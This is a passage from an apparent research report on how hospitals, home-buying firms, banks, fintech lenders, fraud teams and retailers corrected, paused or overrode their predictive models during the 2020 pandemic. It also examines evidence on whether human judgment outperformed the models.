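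The hospital may not have given up much. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a University of Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already spotted. A fully automated warehouse loses much more when it switches off its ordering system, because no staff have been placing the orders.

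### Home buyers that stopped buying

Around the same time, several companies paused an activity that depended on models, which is different from pausing the models themselves. iBuyers use software to estimate a house's value, make the owner a quick cash offer, and then resell the house. Inman (2020), a property news service, reported on March 18 that Opendoor had suspended its purchases on safety grounds. Redfin announced a halt within the same 24 hours. Zillow was still buying that day, and a spokesperson said the company controlled the pace of its purchases. Five days later, Zillow (2020) paused buying in all 24 of its markets.

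When Zillow paused home buying, its announcement cited public health orders and the safety of employees and customers. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, also wanted "to preserve our capital", according to The Real Deal's *Zillow latest iBuyer to press pause* (2020). Masunaga and Khouri quote him in the Los Angeles Times telling investors that buying would resume once the outbreak stabilized and "we feel the housing market is functioning".

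None of these reasons is a fault in a pricing model. Local rules were restricting property transactions, and a company that could not safely send people into houses had reason to stop buying them however good its estimates were. One could still suspect a fault, since software that values a house from recent sales has little data to use when sales stop, and the concern about capital and the state of the market would fit that suspicion.

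The companies had planned for a milder shock. *iBuyers Pause Purchases During Pandemic*, an analyst's note from March 19, lists the measures they had prepared for a fall in the housing market, including higher fees and slower buying. A higher fee would have been an overlay on each offer, so the companies could have kept using their pricing software. The analyst thought this shock was too extreme and uncertain for such measures, because lockdowns might make all property transactions impossible for a while. By the date of the note, Zillow's stock of homes had already fallen to about 1,860, from 2,707 at the end of 2019, according to Zillow.

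The full stop lasted only about a month, but Inman (2021) reported that transactions returned slowly as the companies cautiously re-entered their markets. In a Redfin analysis cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), iBuyers' share of American home purchases was 0.2 percent in the third quarter of 2020, down from 0.9 percent a year earlier. Opendoor's revenue fell from $4.74 billion in 2019 to $2.58 billion in 2020, according to S&P Global.

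A handful of executive decisions had these large consequences. At the Michigan hospital, doctors and nurses kept making decisions about patients throughout the pause. The home-buying companies made no new offers while they were paused, so that period cannot show whether their staff could have priced houses without the software.

### How much the record can show

Nobody appears to have counted the firms outside finance that took decisions back from their models in 2020, or the decisions they took back. The known cases are those that somebody had a reason to publicize. DoorDash described a problem its engineers had solved, on a site for people who might want to work there. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's committee, co-wrote both papers on the sepsis model. Wong and colleagues mention a pause at only one of the four health systems they studied, and that one might have gone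 unreported too if the committee had not included an academic.

Failures are the cases most likely to have gone unpublished. A retailer had little reason to tell a journalist that its buyers had ordered by hand for six weeks and left it with stock to write off, or that its model had ordered the wrong goods for six weeks before anyone noticed. The first omission would make the published cases understate how much people took over, and the second would make them exaggerate it, so the net effect is hard to judge.

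In those cases, the number of decisions and the presence of staff seem to have mattered a great deal. Instacart had far too many items for people to score and retrained its model instead. The hospital could switch off its alerts because staff were already looking after every patient. Demand forecasting at large manufacturers and retailers falls between the two, because there were too many products to forecast one by one but a simple rule could cover them all.

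The results of a simple rule are hard to use as evidence of whether people can replace a model. A manager who switches from a model to a rule based on yesterday's shipments makes one important judgment, that the last few days are a better guide than the last few years, and arithmetic then sets the quantities. If the rule beats the model, the manager deserves credit for seeing that the model had failed and choosing something better. That gives some support to the view that human judgment rescued firms when their models failed, but it does not show that the company's buyers could have set sensible quantities for thousands of products themselves. Similarly, if the rule forecasts zero sales for a shop that is about to reopen, that does not show that a buyer who knew the shop's plans would have made the same mistake.

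## What lenders and fraud teams did

The evidence is better for finance than for retail, partly because supervisors can question banks and partly because American car lenders have to report how they approved many of their loans. The finance evidence shows that managers corrected their models heavily in 2020, usually by moving a threshold or adjusting a total. There is much less evidence that staff took over individual decisions from models. Many online lenders stopped lending altogether.

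### The Bank of England survey

In August 2020, the Bank of England sent a voluntary questionnaire on machine learning and data science to banks it supervises. Bholat and colleagues report answers from 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together held about 88 percent of UK bank assets. About nine of the 26 (35 percent) reported worse model performance.

Half of the 26 banks said the pandemic had made these techniques more important to their future operations, and none said it had made them less important. The Bank had thought that banks might cut investment in them, as firms usually do in a downturn. About a third of the banks had more applications running than before, but only 16 percent had increased funding or staffing for existing ones, and a similar share had reduced it.

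The survey is a poor guide to how badly the models did. Banks could call an effect positive or negative, and small or large, so the nine might include one bank whose marketing model had become slightly worse and another whose loan model had become useless. The question also covered machine learning "and other data science", so some of the problems may have been in simpler analyses. Banks received the questionnaire through their supervisors, which may have made some reluctant to admit problems.

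Most importantly for this report, the Bank did not ask whether people or models were making the decisions, so a bank that had paused its model would have given the same answer as one that had retrained it over a weekend. The Bank's conclusion fits better with firms repairing their models than with a return to human judgment. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), its shorter account of the survey, calls for banks to monitor and validate their models more continuously.

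Small banks also told the Bank that the pandemic had increased their use of outside suppliers, including suppliers of ready-made models. Large banks reported an increase mainly for computing platforms and infrastructure. Bholat and colleagues warn that a bank that buys a model may struggle to interpret its results and monitor its performance, because detailed knowledge of how the model was developed stays outside the bank.

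Suppose a small bank expects its loan officers to step in when its purchased model goes wrong, and the model starts refusing most self-employed applicants. The officers can see the refusals, but they may not know whether the cause is a real fall in income or a gap in the bank statements the model uses. They could override every refusal or none, but they would have little basis for choosing which ones to override. If several banks use the same supplier's model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

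### Higher cut-offs for new loans

In spring 2020, many lenders kept the same credit-scoring models but changed their lending policies, the rules people write to turn a score into a decision. A typical policy might approve everyone above 700, refuse everyone below 620, and send the rest to an underwriter, an employee who judges loan applications.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American lender by assets, was the most prominent lender to tighten its standards. From mid-April, it required a credit score of at least 700 and a down payment of 20 percent for most new mortgages (Dilts Marshall, 2020, *JPMorgan Chase to raise mortgage borrowing standards as economic outlook darkens*). Its minimum down payment had been 3.5 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). On a $300,000 house, the minimum down payment therefore rose from $10,500 to $60,000.

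According to Fortune (2020), Wells Fargo raised its minimum credit score to 680 for the government-backed loans it bought from smaller lenders, although borrowers could usually qualify for federally supported home-buying programs with a score of 580 and 3.5 percent down. Michael Neal of the Urban Institute, a research organization, told Fortune that riskier borrowers could still get a mortgage in March if they paid more, but that by the time of the article some could not get one at all.

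Raising the cut-off works like an overlay, since moving it from 640 to 700 has the same effect as leaving it at 640 and subtracting 60 points from every score. A few executives can change the outcome for thousands of applicants this way, without anyone at the bank having to review them individually. They can also exempt whole groups. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan's new standards did not apply to people who already had a mortgage with the bank, or to a program for lower-income buyers that required a score of 620 and a 3 percent down payment.

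A higher cut-off still depends on the model's ranking. It protects the bank if applicants with a score of 720 remain safer than those with 680, even though both groups have become riskier. It does not screen out a waiter with a score of 760 whose restaurant has just closed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that lenders were "triple-checking employment status", which could catch a lost job that had not yet affected the score. A large down payment helps whether or not anyone foresaw the default, because the bank can recover more of its money by selling the house.

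A lender can target its correction by adding a risk factor to the old score. It might subtract 60 points from the score of every applicant who works in a hotel, restaurant or airline. If the cut-off is 700 and a waiter and a nurse each score 740, the lender would have approved both in February, but in April it would refuse the waiter because his adjusted score is 680. This makes better use of what people know about the lockdown than a uniform cut-off does. But somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and in April 2020 no lender had data on how often waiters defaulted in a pandemic. The penalty would also apply to a waiter whose employer had switched successfully to takeaway meals.

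### How many car loans people decided

The closest thing to a count of decisions that firms moved from models back to people comes from data on American car loans. Lenders that bundle these loans into publicly traded securities must report details of each loan, including whether an automated system or a person underwrote it. *When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025), a job-market paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses these reports to compare lending before and after the pandemic began.

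In this market, an automated check approves some applications, rejects others and forwards the rest to a credit analyst. Analysts at many firms therefore never stopped making credit decisions. Nissan's finance arm manually underwrote more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank manually underwrote all of its loans. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automation.

Lenders with staff and systems for manual underwriting sent few additional applications to them in 2020. Khoei estimates that the automated share of loans fell by 2.6 percentage points, and finds that the share was stable from 2018 to 2022. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters to send the work to. Khoei thinks the others could not quickly find or train enough people, but does not measure how busy their underwriters were.

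The figure may understate the increase in human review, because the data include only loans that lenders made. For example, a lender's underwriters might review 50 applications in a week in 2019 and approve 40. In 2020 they might review 80 and, being more cautious, again approve 40. They review 30 more applications, but the human share of loans stays the same if the automated system also approves as many loans as before.

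Underwriters seem to have become more cautious. Khoei finds that after the pandemic began, automated loans at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies became larger and longer relative to manually approved ones, and attributes this to underwriters tightening their terms. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on manual loans. If Khoei is right that the lenders were charging for the extra risk of relying on their models, the higher relative rates were also an overlay, applied to the price of a loan instead of the decision to grant it.

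### Overlays on expected losses

People intervened most heavily in the models that estimate how much of a bank's existing lending will go bad. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard that British and other European banks follow, a bank must set money aside for losses before borrowers default. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed

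Lenders estimate the probability of default partly from economic forecasts, because borrowers have defaulted more often in the past when unemployment was high. This relationship weakened in 2020 because governments paid the wages of furloughed workers and lenders let borrowers skip payments, which prevented many defaults that would have happened in an ordinary recession.

Suppose a bank has lent £500 million to hotels and restaurants and would lose 40 percent of any loan that defaulted. The table shows how its managers might have corrected the model. The figures are invented, but banks corrected their models in the same direction.

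| | Default probability, model | Expected loss, model | Default probability, managers | Overlay | Money set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 2% | £4m | 2% | none | £4m |
| June 2020 | 10% | £20m | 8% | −£4m | £16m |
| June 2021 | 2.5% | £5m | 3.5% | +£2m | £7m |

In June 2020, terrible economic forecasts raise the model's estimate to £20 million (£500 million × 10 percent × 40 percent). The managers expect government support to prevent a fifth of those defaults, so they subtract £4 million. A year later, the economic outlook has improved and few borrowers have missed a payment, so the model's estimate falls to £5 million. The managers suspect that the support has only delayed some failures, so they add £2 million.

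The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, reported the size of firms' judgmental adjustments in a letter to finance chiefs, *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting* (Saporta, 2021). On a weighted average, the adjustments reduced the expected losses from firms' models by about 9 percent at June 2020 and increased them by about 21 percent at June 2021. These averages include some adjustments that firms made inside their models, so they cover slightly more than overlays in the strict sense.

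In 2020, British firms on average used judgment to lower the losses their models predicted, because the models had overreacted to the economic forecasts. A year later the models had become optimistic, and firms used judgment to raise the predicted losses. If a firm made the average adjustment on both dates and reported the same expected loss each time, its modelled loss would have fallen by about a quarter in between, with judgment offsetting the entire fall.

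Firms disagreed widely about how much correction was needed. In June 2020, the adjustments ranged from a reduction of more than 30 percent at one firm to an increase of 73 percent at another. A year later, they were all in the same direction but still ranged from 7 to 78 percent. Some of this variation must reflect different loans and models, since a firm whose model had overreacted less needed a smaller reduction. But the firms are unlikely to have all had equally good forecasts.

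Saporta describes several ways in which banks reached their numbers for vulnerable industries. Some adjusted the risk ratings of every borrower in an industry, much like the penalty on waiters. Others had staff examine a sample of borrowers individually, then applied the corrections to similar borrowers. Banks also made their annual reviews of business customers more demanding, for example by checking whether a borrower could carry the extra debt it had taken on during the pandemic. Unlike an industry-wide adjustment, an individual review can distinguish a restaurant with plenty of cash from weaker ones.

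Banks also used judgment in the economic forecasts behind their loss models. They run the models on several scenarios, from mild to severe, and average the results using probabilities that people choose. In June 2021, firms gave their most severe scenario a probability ranging from 2 to 30 percent. Giving that scenario full weight would have increased reported expected losses by 68 percent at the average firm. Some firms raised the probability of bad outcomes late in the process, and the supervisor could not see robust analysis to support the change.

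Retraining was less attractive to banks than to Instacart, which had cut its training data to the last ten days. Knowing that a grocery shelf was empty yesterday helps predict whether it is empty today, but a borrower's lack of missed payments in 2020 is poor evidence about 2022 if the bank had suspended those payments. Some banks therefore postponed updating their models to keep recent data out. Saporta accepted that reliable replacements needed more real data and would take time, but complained that the delays left banks with a backlog of models built on data several years old.

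The overlays are hard to compare with later losses because a bank's losses on a loan can take years to appear. But banks soon thought they had set aside more than necessary. Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021) covers 26 banks, whose charges for expected losses were six times as high in the first half of 2020 as a year earlier. In the first half of 2021 these charges fell by 86 percent, to slightly below their 2019 level, and nine of the banks released more money than they set aside.

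Changes in overlays accounted on average for 54 percent of the effect on profits in that half-year, up from 27 percent at the end of 2020, so people were responsible for much of the movement. This does not prove that the caution of 2020 was a mistake, because governments extended their support after banks had made their estimates, and a release of money is itself a forecast that the losses will not come. But if British banks also ended up with too much set aside, those that had reduced their models' estimates in June 2020 were right to lower them but did not lower them enough.

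Many of these models used traditional statistics. Banks have long predicted defaults with regressions, which fit a fairly simple formula to past data and are easier for supervisors and auditors to check than machine learning. Overlays are therefore good evidence of how people correct a model in unfamiliar conditions, but weaker evidence about machine learning in particular. Both kinds of model can become unreliable in such conditions. Reg Report's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders* (2020) describes research by Hua Kiefer and Tom Mayock, published by the American deposit insurer, on the instability of statistical and machine learning models. They considered this instability a particular risk for financial technology firms that rely heavily on such models to approve loans and manage accounts.

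### Why online lenders stopped

Those firms, usually called fintech lenders, had the most automated lending, and much of it stopped in March 2020. Donato (2020) reports in *Online Lenders Struggling as the Economic Crisis Deepens* that by mid-May, Square and Kabbage had stopped lending completely and OnDeck had paused most of its loans. This does not necessarily mean that the lenders shut off their models because they realized the models no longer worked.

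*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021) is the best study of the collapse, though it has supported two explanations at different times. It uses data from an online platform where small businesses apply to dozens of lenders. Applications in March 2020 were double those of a year earlier, and the applicants' credit scores had not fallen. Yet an applicant's chance of receiving an offer dropped from 48.2 to 14.4 percent during the month, and by the last week of March, completed loans were down 80 percent from February.

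Ben-David and colleagues considered whether lenders had become afraid of the borrowers or had run out of money. Fintech lenders have no deposits. They borrow from banks and investors or sell their loans on, and when existing loans lose value, this funding can dry up. In the revised version of November 2022, the authors found more support for the shortage of money, for several reasons:

- A lender worried about borrowers should charge more, favor safer customers and avoid badly affected industries. Offers to restaurants did fall more than others, but this explained little of the decline, and the terms of loans barely changed until the last week of March.
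- The typical lender carried on as it had in February and then suddenly cut its lending to almost nothing.
- Lenders that specialized in risky borrowers generally dropped out first. Their existing loans were the likeliest to go bad, so their funding should have run short first.
- Stricter lenders went on making offers to applicants whom less strict lenders turned down. Because the applicant was the same, uncertainty about that applicant's business could not explain the difference.

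Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz published the study in a journal in 2025 with a new title and emphasis. *Models behaving badly* concludes that most lenders cut back or halted lending "likely due to the heightened risk of model miscalibration". The earlier version had treated the unchanged loan terms as evidence against fear of the borrowers as the cause. The 2025 version takes them as a sign that lenders kept using their old models until they recognized that the models were inadequate.

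A funding shortage could explain the sudden stops, but so could distrust of the models, since a lender that distrusts its model may distrust every score it produces. The order in which lenders left fits a funding shortage better, though models may also have been least reliable for the riskiest borrowers. Distrust of the models could also have contributed to the funding shortage. Prices of assets tied to fintech lending collapsed in March, and some investors may have sold them because they doubted the models behind the loans.

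Comparing fintech lenders with banks does not show whether model failure or a lack of cash caused the collapse in fintech lending. Banks kept lending to small businesses, but they had both deposits to lend and information about their customers that a score leaves out. A better test would be whether online lenders that had plenty of cash but relied only on their models also stopped lending. Until someone checks this, model failure is a plausible but unproven cause.

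People did not take over the lending decisions. Ben-David and colleagues found that lenders answered applications at least as quickly in March as before, which would be surprising if staff had started reviewing them by hand. Small businesses that needed money usually received no offer.

### Loans that needed no credit decision

Government guarantees also removed the decision. Under the UK's Bounce Back Loan Scheme, the government promised to repay the lender in full if a business defaulted, and businesses could borrow without any assessment of their creditworthiness. With the guarantee, the lender's expected loss was zero whether the probability of default was 5 percent or 50 percent, so the lender had no financial reason to estimate it.

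Bholat and colleagues report that businesses made more than 1.6 million applications to the scheme without a credit check between March and October 2020, compared with about 160,000 to the two coronavirus loan schemes for businesses that needed larger sums. The scheme without a credit check therefore received more than nine in ten of the applications to the three schemes.

The government judged that getting money to businesses quickly was worth the defaults, and it applied that judgment to every applicant. Loan officers did not assess these borrowers in the model's place. Some banks used machine learning to process the large number of applications for guaranteed loans, rather than to choose borrowers, and banks later used it to look for the riskier loans among those already made.

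American lenders had a similar opportunity from late March 2020, when the government created the Paycheck Protection Program for small businesses. Fintech lenders became important distributors of the program's loans, partly because they were used to serving customers who had no relationship with a bank. Ben-David and colleagues cite research that found high rates of fraud in these fintech loans. A lender may not need to assess whether an applicant will repay a guaranteed loan, but it still needs to check that the business exists.

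### False alarms in fraud detection

Fraud teams could not stop processing payments, because customers still had to buy groceries. But honest purchases had begun to look suspicious. For example, a woman of seventy who had always shopped in person near her home might spend £180 in April 2020 at an online supermarket she had never used, then buy a laptop an hour later so that she could see her grandchildren. In the earlier years of data used to train fraud models, that pattern mostly appeared when somebody had stolen a card number.

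Because fraud is rare, a small rise in the share of honest payments that look suspicious creates a lot of work. Suppose a card company handles a million payments a day and 0.2 percent are fraudulent, the rate in the Worldline data described earlier. Its model flags 80 percent of the frauds. It also flags 1 percent of honest payments in normal times and 3 percent in lockdown.

| | Normal day | Lockdown |
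|---|---|---|
| Honest payments flagged | 9,980 | 29,940 |
| Frauds flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Total alerts | 11,580 | 31,540 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 14% | 5% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 965 hours | 2,628 hours |

If people review every alert, the company needs about 330 reviewers working eight-hour days instead of about 120. A reviewer looks at the cardholder's past payments, may call to ask whether the purchase is genuine, and then releases or blocks the payment. Without more reviewers, customers wait longer, or the company has to let some flagged payments through unchecked.

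This return to human judgment is unusual because no manager has to choose it. A payment that the software would have approved in February goes to a person in April because it now scores above the threshold for review. When a cardholder confirms a payment, the company also gets an example of a legitimate transaction for retraining the model.

Worldline's investigators checked the 100 riskiest cases each day. In a lockdown, their workload would stay the same, but more of those cases would involve honest shoppers, so they would find fewer frauds. A company that looked only at its investigators' workload would not notice the problem.

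Featurespace's adjustment for garden equipment and power tools dealt with the problem before human review. If engineers set the software to treat a sudden £400 purchase at a garden center as normal for spring 2020, the payment never reaches a reviewer. But thieves also buy power tools, which are easy to resell, so a correction that is too generous lets real fraud through.

The arithmetic also makes more believable the argument by Featurespace's founder that the system held up because people were mostly doing less of what they had done before. If payments in the example had halved while the false alarm rate tripled, alerts would have risen by about a third, to 15,770 a day, instead of nearly tripling. A card company whose customers had stopped traveling might have coped with its existing staff, while an online supermarket with twice its usual orders would have been overwhelmed.

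The Bank of England did not ask banks how many payments or alerts their staff had reviewed, so its survey cannot show which situation was more common. Its questionnaire listed financial crime among the areas where models might have run into problems or opportunities. Around a third of the banks said the pandemic had encouraged planned investment in machine learning and data science for financial crime, which suggests they planned to automate more.

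Such investment can reduce the need for reviewers in normal times. Bholat and colleagues mention a large UK bank that used machine learning to cut false alarms about money laundering by 70 percent. If a bank made a similar cut in false alarms and kept only three of every ten reviewers, and false alarms then tripled, those three would have 90 percent of the work that ten used to do.

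## Whether people decided better than the models

Purchasing managers at one European online grocer probably did not make better decisions in 2020 than simple formulas would have. In *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) compared the managers' orders with those the formulas would have placed. The formulas would have kept products in stock on more days, though the study's design favors them in at least one important way. No other published study seems to test people against a model so directly for that year. Most other research on whether people improve on a model comes from ordinary years, and the results conflict.

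### How managers could override the grocer's software

Every day, the grocer's software forecast demand for each product over the next 30 days. It then recommended an order using the rule described earlier: forecast demand over the lead time, plus safety stock, minus stock on hand and on order. It based the safety stock on how wrong its forecasts had been:

safety stock = multiple × spread of past forecast errors

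The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the errors typically lie from their average. The multiple depends on how rarely the firm wants to run out of stock. If the errors follow a bell curve, a multiple of 1.645 provides enough stock in 95 cases out of 100.

Suppose the grocer expects to sell 300 cartons of oat milk over the lead time. The spread of its forecast errors is 40, and it has 250 cartons in stock or on the way. The safety stock is 1.645 × 40, or about 66, so the software recommends an order of 300 + 66 − 250 = 116. A manager who fears a rush triples the safety stock to 197, which raises the order to 247.

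Managers could change the safety stock more freely than the other numbers, because the forecasts came from a separate system that was awkward to edit and auditors relied on the inventory figures. A manager who thought the forecast of 300 was too low could therefore get a bigger order by raising the safety stock.

Tripling the safety stock may be right. If the spread of errors has risen from 40 to 120, the rule calls for 197 cartons. If it has risen only to 60, the rule calls for 99, and the manager has bought about 99 too many. That excess matters less for oat milk, which keeps for months, than it would for lettuce, which spoils sooner.

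### Why the grocer's rule was slow

Wang and colleagues infer that the software measured the spread over the previous 30 days, which made it slow to adjust for the same reason as a four-week moving average. Suppose the spread jumps from 40 to 120 overnight. Ten days later, the window covers twenty days of small errors and ten days of large ones. Averaging the squares and taking the root gives the new estimate:

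√[(20 × 40² + 10 × 120²) / 30] ≈ 77

At that point the safety stock is 126 cartons, when the firm needs 197.

Exponential smoothing is a faster method. Each day it combines the previous squared spread with the square of the latest error. With a weight of 0.5, each counts for half, so a past error's influence halves every day.

| Days since the jump | Spread, 30-day window | Spread, smoothing |
|---|---|---|
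| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 45 | 89 |
| 3 | 54 | 113 |
| 10 | 77 | 120 |
| 20 | 101 | 120 |
| 30 | 120 | 120 |

The table assumes that every error is of typical size for its period. Real errors vary from day to day, and so will an estimate that gives half its weight to the latest one. But smoothing also recovers quickly. Ten days after the spread falls back to 40, the smoothed estimate is 40 again, while the 30-day window still gives 101 and the firm keeps overstocking.

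Neither method can react until the forecast errors occur. The firm also can't measure the error in a forecast until the lead time it covers has passed, and lead times at this grocer ranged from one to 14 days. A manager who heard the government announce a lockdown could raise the safety stock the same evening. People therefore had a chance to beat even the faster formula for the first few days, and the 30-day rule for several weeks.

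### The managers' orders against the formulas

Wang and colleagues obtained one distribution center's daily records for 28 products in 2020, including fruit, raw meat, drinks and toiletries, and for 17 kinds of fresh fruit and vegetables in the year to September 2019. They then simulated the warehouse, including expired food and deliveries smaller than the grocer had ordered. They compared the managers' actual orders with three ways of setting the safety stock: the 30-day rule, smoothing, and GARCH, a more complicated model that economists use for changing volatility. The demand forecasts were the same throughout.

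The main measure was availability, the share of days on which a product was still in stock after the day's sales. In 2020, availability was 10.6 percent higher (8.9 percentage points) under the firm's own rule than under the managers' orders, and 16.2 percent higher (13.6 points) under smoothing. GARCH did no better than smoothing. These figures imply an availability of about 84 percent for the managers, 93 percent for the firm's rule and just under 98 percent for smoothing. Over the 336 days scored, the average product would have run out on about 54 days under the managers, 24 under the firm's rule and 8 under smoothing.

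With so few products, the advantage of the firm's own rule is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.8 points.

The managers ran out of products even though, on average, they held 2.3 more days' worth of sales in stock than the firm's rule would have required. The rule would also have cut waste by two-thirds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the managers exaggerated the uncertainty, but that alone should have led to fewer shortages. The extra stock must often have been of the wrong products or arrived at the wrong time. For example, a warehouse that holds 400 cartons on four days and none on the fifth runs out, even though it has more stock on average than one that always holds 200. Managers who raised the safety stock after a shortage and then left it high could have produced that pattern, though the researchers did not test this.

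The managers were already cautious before the pandemic. In the pre-pandemic data, availability was nearly the same under the managers as under the formulas, but smoothing would have needed 39 percent less stock.

On these figures, the managers did worse than the firm's rule at the time. The further gain from smoothing supports the repair reading's case for models that adapt faster. Smoothing needs less data than the 30-day window, and Wang and colleagues got similar results whether they set the weight arbitrarily at 0.5 or kept optimizing it. The grocer could have switched to smoothing in April 2020.

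### How far to trust the comparison

The biggest problem is that the researchers used sales as the measure of demand. Suppose 150 customers want a product but the managers have only 100 in stock, so the records show sales of 100. If a formula would have stocked 120, the simulation still records only 100 sales, and the formula passes the test with 20 left over. In reality, customers would have bought those 20 too, and the product would have run out.

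Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not say which way it biases the result. It very probably favors the formulas. They could gain on the managers only on days when the managers ran out of stock, and sales are most likely to understate demand on those days. This is partly offset because a firm that had sold more would also have forecast more and placed larger orders. Still, the true gap was probably smaller than 8.9 points.

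The results are also averages for the year. Two weeks make up only 4 percent of the days scored, so the managers could have done much better than the rule when lockdown began and still done worse over the whole year. Hollister's claim that people cope better than models with a new situation is mainly about those early weeks, so the annual figures neither support nor refute it.

The rule that beat the managers was a short formula that a clerk could work out on paper, not a machine learning model. It set only the safety stock, so the comparison does not show whether the managers would have forecast demand better than the grocer's forecasting system. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people found it especially hard to judge changes in the amount of uncertainty. But a buyer may know that toilet paper sales are about to jump without being able to say whether the spread of errors is 60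 or 120.

### Aversion or a reasonable reaction

Wang and colleagues describe the managers' behavior as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015, after finding that people forgave an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. In later laboratory work, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people reject even superior algorithms when outcomes are very uncertain, so a pandemic would be a likely time for algorithm aversion.

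The evidence of aversion at the grocer is indirect because the researchers did not have the software's recommendations and reconstructed them from one interviewee's description of the rule. Actual orders followed the reconstructed recommendations fairly well before the pandemic. In 2020, actual orders were generally larger, and guessing the average order would have predicted them more accurately than the reconstruction did.

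Managers may have appeared to override the software more because they distrusted it, but the products had changed too. The earlier data contain only fresh produce, while the 2020 data include drinks and toiletries. Some suppliers, particularly those selling goods that keep, accepted orders only in fixed batches. If the software recommends 116 cartons and the supplier sells them in hundreds, a manager who trusts the software completely still has to order 100 or 200. The published formula does not account for this, so some of the apparent overriding may have been rounding.

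Managers also had a good reason, unrelated to aversion, to order more than they needed. If a supplier is delivering half of every order, a grocer that needs 100 cartons should ask for 200. This does not explain why the managers did worse, because the simulation applied the same shortfalls to the formulas. The researchers could not measure what the managers were thinking, and partly blame a shortage of spare staff time during the crisis.

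Even unbiased planners would be expected to override forecasts more often in a crisis, because the forecasts get worse. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. Planners sensibly lowered forecasts that had been too high, raised those that had been too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. But they also showed a bias, reacting more strongly to the same poor performance when it came from an AI system. If that was also true in 2020, firms with machine learning forecasts would have seen more overriding than firms with older software whose forecasts were equally inaccurate.

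Managers also depart from automated order recommendations in normal times. In the field experiment described in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none.

### An experiment that ran into the pandemic

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested machine learning forecasts with different amounts of human involvement at a multinational maker of consumer goods that supplied one of China's largest online retailers. The company's system combined a neural network with a standard statistical method and produced forecasts in six steps. The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three groups. The model worked alone in the first group, while forecasters could intervene at the two main steps in the second and at all six in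 the third. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience.

The experiment ran for 50 weeks and ended in April 2020. The table shows average forecast errors from the final week, and lower numbers are better. The researchers constructed the two-week and thirteen-week measures differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Products and forecast horizon | Model alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
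|---|---|---|---|
| New, two weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, thirteen weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, two weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, thirteen weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Revilla and colleagues conclude that human intervention is least useful when the forecast horizon is short and uncertainty is high. By high uncertainty they mean that a product had been on sale for less than six months, so they are not describing conditions like those of March 2020. For these newer products, full human involvement more than doubled the two-week forecast error. Moderate involvement reduced that error by more than a third for established products.

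Toilet paper in a lockdown does not clearly belong in any one row. It would count as a low-uncertainty product in this experiment because it had been on sale for decades, but its sales history had suddenly become a poor guide to demand. The researchers think the model did well on new products because it could draw on patterns in related ones, but in spring 2020 sales of related products were changing too. They also argue that people are useful for established products because they can spot a disruption the model has missed, which seems closer to the toilet paper case.

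Applying their findings to the pandemic, the researchers suggest that forecasters who relied on past experience often did badly, and that firms should have depended on automation at first and brought in more human knowledge for the second wave. They offer no measurements to support this advice. The experiment's final week fell during the pandemic, but they report no earlier week to compare it with, so the experiment cannot show whether people became more or less useful when the shock arrived.

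### What planners' changes achieve in ordinary times

Before the pandemic, planners at some firms changed forecasts far more often than planners at others. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a food manufacturer whose staff changed 91 percent of the forecasts from its expensive software. At a retailer with more than 26,000 forecasts a week, four people changed only about 8 percent, or about 500 each a week.

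Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Presumably, a planner who cuts a forecast from 100 to 60 has heard that a big customer canceled, while one who raises it from 100 to 103 has no such news. Planners were much less successful when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, and their increases were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism.

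Later work with more data is less encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

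That finding is a problem for the rescue reading, which depends on people knowing things that the model does not. But in an ordinary week planners may know little of importance that the software lacks, whereas in March 2020 every planner knew something important that was not in the sales history.

Fildes and Goodwin mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt planners to change the next one. This habit does harm in ordinary times when the error was due to chance, but it might have helped in the shock. If demand has just moved from 100 to 400, the latest error is the best evidence planners have.

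*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) provides the evidence closest to the models in question. It covers 30 million AI-generated forecasts at a large European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners' large downward changes to the forecasts were generally accurate, but their large upward changes were more common and often wrong. Overall, the planners did not improve accuracy.

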